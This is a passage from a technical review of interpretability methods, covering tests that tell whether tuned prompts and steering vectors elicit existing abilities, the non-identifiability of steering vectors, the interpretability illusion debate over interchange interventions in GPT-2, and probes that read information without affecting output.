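One useful test is to hold back a whole range of inputs instead of a random sample. If a prompt was tuned on sums of two-digit numbers, the experimenter could test it on five-digit sums, decimals and numbers written as words. Success on all of these would make it unlikely that the prompt had stored a table of answers. The experimenter should also test the original model on the same inputs, because failure means little if the model never had the ability. Even success is not conclusive, since the fine-tuned model in *Beyond Owls* had certainly learned something new and still scored 0.70 on decimals.

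A model with random weights is a useful control but may be too hard to tune. A better comparison would be a model of the same design, trained on similar text without the relevant knowledge. If the same tuning works only on the model with the knowledge, that is good evidence of elicitation. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports similar controlled experiments, in which a model's prior knowledge determined how much information it needed from fine-tuning.

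The amount of training data needed also helps tell an existing ability from a taught one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain how a single example can be enough for elicitation. Suppose a model's training has left 1,024 equally likely rules for a task, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. An example with that answer identifies the rule, removing $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits of uncertainty. The example doesn't contain the rule, so the model must already have it. *Bits That Count* found that when the ability already existed, one example was often enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance.

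Experimenters can vary the number of trained values in the same way. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95 percent required training thousands or tens of thousands. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, so half of the improvement probably required little new content, though some of that half may come from learning the answer format. The 95 percent result is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability, because 10,000 parameters can hold 20 kilobytes.

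Donoway and colleagues combine final performance and speed of learning in one measure, excess description length. During the first pass through the training data, one records the loss on each example before the model trains on it. One then subtracts what the same number of examples would cost after training:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\,x_i,y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

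Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};\,x_i,y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. For a tuned probe, only the trained numbers change from step to step. If the losses are measured in bits, the sum is the length of the message needed to send all the labels to someone who has the same model and trains it the same way.

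Suppose two tunings for film reviews both end with a test loss of 0.1 bits per label. In the first, the loss is 1 bit per label for five examples and 0.1 bits after that, so the total excess over the final loss is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. In the second, the loss averages 0.6 bits per label over 2,000 examples, so the excess is 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000 bits. Although the final performance is the same, the first tuning looks like elicitation and the second like teaching.

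If every example has a random label, the excess is about zero. Memorising the training labels doesn't help with new ones, so new labels are as hard to predict at the end of training as at the beginning. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word keeps its random label in new sentences. The excess would be positive there, because memorising each word's label helps on the test.

The measure needs some care with tuned prompts. Early losses can come mostly from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The result also depends on the training method. If a soft prompt learns slowly, its losses stay high for many examples even when the model already has the ability, which would wrongly suggest that the tuning taught it. A sensible reference point is the same tuning method applied to a task the model certainly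 could not do before, such as imitating a random network.

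## Telling the model's own representation from one that merely works

Even when tuning clearly brings out an ability the model already had, the trained vector need not resemble anything the model computes when it uses that ability without the tuning. Training selects a vector only by its effect on the output, and many vectors may have the same effect. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence can narrow these vectors down to one.

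### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions it does not. If we add a small vector $\alpha v$ to an activation $h$, the scores $o$ for the next token change roughly linearly:

$$o(h+\alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v+v_0) = Jv$, so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect. The set of all such $v_0$ is the null space of $J$.

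Suppose an activation has only three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the output depends only on $x + 2y$. Adding either $(1, 0, 0)$ or $(-1, 1, 5)$ to the activation raises $x + 2y$ by 1, so both vectors have the same effect on the output. Yet their cosine similarity is $-1/\sqrt{27} \approx -0.19$, which means they point more than 90° apart. No amount of output data could show which of them the model uses.

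Gradient descent chooses between them, but for a reason unrelated to which one the model uses. The gradient of $x + 2y$ is $(1, 2, 0)$, so a vector trained from zero can only move along that direction, and it reaches the same effect at $(0.2, 0.4, 0)$. If $y$ never varies on ordinary text, the model carries its information in $x$, but the trained vector still points mostly along $y$.

The proof assumes that $J$ has a null space, which is doubtful for the residual stream. Scores for tens of thousands of tokens can easily depend on all 4,096 numbers in an activation, and $v_0$ would need to have no effect on any text, not just on one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual stream of GPT-2 small after layer 8 and found no direction that all later components ignore. More likely, many directions have weak effects. Two vectors can then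 differ a good deal and still work about equally well, but how closely their effects match depends on the size of the difference.

### The tests on Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to it, and classifiers scored the model's answers to 100 new prompts with and without this addition. The measure of difference was Cohen's d,

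$$d = \frac{\text{mean score}_1 - \text{mean score}_2}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}},$$

and they counted anything below 0.2 in size as equivalent. With ten random vectors per trait, the average was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

The added vectors may have been too short to matter. The paper does not report the length of the steering vectors. If one has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 produces a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the original, and it would be surprising if the new vector behaved differently.

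An appendix describes a fairer test, in which the perpendicular vector is as long as the steering vector $v$. Adding it to $v$ moved Qwen's next-token scores 85 to 105 percent as far as the steering itself had, and Llama's 54 to 84 percent as far. A vector in the null space would have barely moved them. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this movement was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the scores from steering with $v$ and those from steering with a random vector of the same length. But if the later layers responded equally to every direction, with no null space, the ratio would still be about 0.71, because the ends of two perpendicular vectors of length $L$ are $\sqrt{2}L$ apart. The ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

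It is also unclear how much effect the steering had. The paper gives no Cohen's d for steering against no steering, and if steering hardly changes the scores, all vectors will look equivalent. A comparison with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, suggests that this happened. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that its cosine similarity with the steering vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet |d| was below 0.27 in all ten cases. They take this as evidence that very different vectors work equally well. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since its reverse describes the same line. If these vectors had strong effects, some of the ten would probably have shifted the trait in the wrong direction and produced a large d, so the simpler explanation is that neither kind of vector had much effect.

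A small d also doesn't establish equivalence. If steering has a d of 0.3, a change of 0.12 is 40 percent of the effect. An equivalence test also requires the whole confidence interval to lie within the chosen limits, and with 100 answers in each group, the 95 percent interval around a single d extends about 0.28 in either direction. In another of their experiments, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifier scores, but more noise should make d smaller, because d is calculated by dividing by the spread of the scores.

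Finally, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from the activations for 200 prompts. Llama's activations varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions, and the researchers treated the rest as having no effect. But a direction can affect the output even if the activations barely vary along it. In the example above, $y$ never varies, but the output is twice as sensitive to it as to $x$. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimated null space matches the one in the proof. Their argument is still a sound warning, but these experiments don't show how far it applies to real models.

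### Perpendicular vectors that work and that don't

A more direct approach is to look for further vectors that are perpendicular to one that works. Jacob and Turner (2024) found over 800 perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. By contrast, Sinii and colleagues trained additional vectors for mathematical reasoning at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, forcing each to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. None matched the original, and accuracy fell with each additional vector.

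Both results can be right. In the example with $x + 2y$, many vectors perpendicular to $(1, 0, 0)$ still work, such as $(0, 0.5, 0)$. But every vector perpendicular to the trained one, $(0.2, 0.4, 0)$, satisfies $x + 2y = 0$ and has no effect on the output. The closer a vector is to the direction in which the output is most sensitive, the less effect a vector perpendicular to it can have.

For the same reason, 800 vectors that work don't necessarily use 800 different mechanisms. Up to 800 mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$ with the same direction. If they are long enough, and the rest of each vector is harmless, they can all act through that direction.

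The two tasks also differ in that code is easy to recognise and a small intervention may be enough to make a model write it, whereas accuracy in mathematics is a matter of degree. Running both procedures on the same model and task would show which difference matters.

### Vectors that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues describe a way for a trained direction to work perfectly although the model never uses it. They study interchange interventions along a single direction. Copying the coordinate along a unit vector $v$ from text $A$ into the run on text $B$ gives

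$$\tilde h_B = h_B + \big(v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B\big)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search trains $v$ until this edit changes the output as intended. If a model then completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the change suggests that $v$ is where the model represents the city.

Their counterexample is a network with three neurons. For an input $x$, the neurons $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero for every input.

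Now take $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third neuron. If the input is 1 for $B$ and 5 for $A$, the edit turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. The information about $A$ came from the disconnected neuron and reached the output through the dormant one.

A transformer's MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has a matrix that maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. Given a sentence that says Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name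 came first or second, that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little.

They trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it, then tested both on sentences with new names and wording. The table shows how much each edit reduced the lead of the correct name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100 percent means the wrong name is ahead on average.

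| What the edit copies from the other sentence | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The coordinate along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

No direction in the residual stream is wholly without effect, so there they removed the part that three important later heads cannot read.

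The three edits have roughly the same effect in the residual stream. In the MLP, removing the trained direction's disconnected part eliminates most of its effect, and copying the entire activation, which contains that direction, does not reduce the lead at all.

Another possible explanation is that the MLP represents the order of the names twice, in two parts that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they find it unlikely. They still found such a direction, with an even stronger effect, after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the direction does not depend on anything the MLP learned. They also expect a similar direction in every MLP that lies between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task.

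The same pattern appears for stored facts in GPT-2-XL. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can change a fact by editing the weights of a layer that does not seem to store it.

A steering vector adds the same amount for every text, so it can push activations along a dormant direction without a disconnected direction to supply information. An edit that depends on the activation, such as LoReFT, can use both directions.

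### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the training method being criticized, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful description of what the model represents will often include such directions. On this view, Makelov and colleagues discovered a fact about the network's geometry, and if an effect disappears when the ignored part is removed, that does not prove the effect was an illusion.

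They support this with the three-neuron network, where everyone agrees that the third neuron, $(0, 0, 1)$, is the right direction. Removing its ignored part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. An edit using only this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The right direction keeps 20 percent of its effect, so it would count as an illusion too.

That figure depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled. Its length is less than 1, and Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to 1. Wu and colleagues state that this would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss, and the output is 5 again. Their criticism still holds, because the misleading direction does no worse than the right one. With rescaling, both directions keep their full effect. Without it, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent and the right one keeps 20 percent. The test therefore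 fails to tell the right direction from the misleading one in the example that introduced the problem.

The toy network is a special case because its output is a single number, so only one direction affects it. In GPT-2, the same test gave very different results for the MLP and the residual stream. The random-weight result does not depend on the toy network.

Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in the MLP too weak to need explaining. The edit made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They warn that the lead can shrink by half without changing the model's behaviour, for example when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is true, but GPT-2's average lead is much larger. It favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the lead by 46.7 percent brings that down to roughly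 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger because each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction supports only the uninteresting hypothesis that the direction makes the model return the answer the direction was trained to produce.

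Both groups place the information in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the trained direction flipped about 70 percent of answers when applied to the residual stream after layer 8, and 4 percent when applied to the MLP. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that works outside the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues have the better case for readers who want to know what GPT-2 ordinarily does.

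### Edits that are too flexible

Both groups use only straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) drop that restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They allow any invertible function to transform the activations before coordinates are swapped between texts and the result is transformed back. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, this procedure can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, a language model with random weights passed every interchange test for the same name task, although it could not do the task.

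A tuned probe's success is therefore weaker evidence the more freedom its edit has. A fixed vector has the least freedom, a low-rank edit has more, and a trained neural network that rewrites activations could make almost any claim about the model come out true. This makes the random-model control especially useful for flexible edits. Restricting the edit to straight lines prevents such trivial successes, but it assumes that the model represents the property along a line.

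### When one direction is a poor fit

That assumption can fail, which may be why steering is often unreliable. Braun looked for the cause in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for contrasting answers. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

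Averaging a set of differences always produces a vector, even when the differences have little in common, so checking how well they agree is an easy way to spot a vector that represents nothing in particular. But this evidence is correlational, and good agreement doesn't show that the model uses the vector's direction, because the differences may all share an irrelevant feature.

Braun also computed vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and all seven kinds tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This is better evidence of non-identifiability than results from adding short random vectors, because each of Braun's vectors came from a procedure that researchers might use. It also suggests that reliability depends more on the behaviour and the model than on the choice of vector.

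### Readable without being causal

A diagnostic probe can go wrong in the opposite way, by finding a direction that carries the information but has no effect. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training. At each stage, Xun trained a linear probe for the variable that determined the right answer in four kinds of task, then added a unit vector along the probe's direction.

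After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, probes could already read the variable in every model, ranking a positive example above a negative one at least 99 percent of the time. The models' own answer scores took much longer to reflect it. In the largest model, the share of pairs that these scores ranked correctly rose from 52 percent to 91 percent, passing 90 percent only at the end of training.

Steering along the probe's direction helped in only one of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. In the remaining 43, its effect was within the normal range for random directions. About two of 48 results would fall outside that range by chance, so the five that did are not many. The representations mostly did not become causal at all in these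 experiments, although the paper's subtitle says that they become readable before they become causal.

The edits were small, however. A step of 1 is less than half the typical size (2.16) of the largest model's coordinate along the probe's direction at the end of training. The largest effect on the answer score anywhere was 0.016, while random directions typically moved the largest model's score by 0.033. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, which counts against the objection that the edits were too small. Swapping the whole coordinate between texts with different answers would be a stronger test. The study also lacks a random-model control, which matters most for the earliest results.

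Xun tested only directions chosen because the information could be read from them. A vector trained to change the output might have worked at the same place, but it would have the opposite weakness. A diagnostic probe may find a disconnected direction, which carries the information but doesn't affect the output, while tuning may find a dormant one, which can change the output but doesn't normally carry the information. The model's own representation should both carry the information and affect the output, preferably through the same part of the vector.

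### Tests that narrow the choice

One can test whether a model uses a direction $v$ by removing it and checking whether the model gets worse, but this can mislead in the same way as interchange. Removal subtracts the activation's component along $v$, leaving $h - (v\cdot h)\,v$. In the three-neuron network, removing the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ turns $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output becomes $-x + x = 0$. The network fails completely, although it never used that direction, because the removal activates the dormant neuron.

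Switching off whole components avoids this. Setting the first two neurons to zero leaves the output at $x$, but switching off the third loses it. Similarly, replacing the entire MLP activation in GPT-2 showed that the trained direction there was suspect. However, other components sometimes take over the work of a disabled one, so the model may have been using a component even if disabling it does no harm.

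An experimenter can detect many dormant directions with little compute by running the model on ordinary text, without editing its activations, and measuring how far the activations vary along $v$. The measurement must use only the part of $v$ that affects the output. In GPT-2's MLP, the part of the trained direction that doesn't affect the output clearly separated sentences with different name orders, while the part that does hardly separated them. The measurement also helps show whether an edit is realistic. If the coordinate stays between −2 and 2 on ordinary text and steering sets it to 15, the result describes a state that the model may never enter without the edit.

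Agreement between different methods is again better evidence than agreement between repeated runs of one method, such as those that refitted the vectors in activation scaling. In the name task, Makelov and colleagues compared the trained residual-stream direction with one computed from the attention of three later heads, without using the model's answers. The cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. A low similarity would not have shown that either direction was wrong, since vectors can differ in ways that hardly affect the model. When similarity is low, it is better to compare the two vectors' effects on later activations.

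An interpretation should also predict something that the vector was not trained to produce. A plausible label is not enough, because a soft prompt can read as a description of one task while making the model perform another. If the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 carries the order of the names, the attention heads that earlier research identified as the source of this information should write along it, and Makelov and colleagues found that they do.
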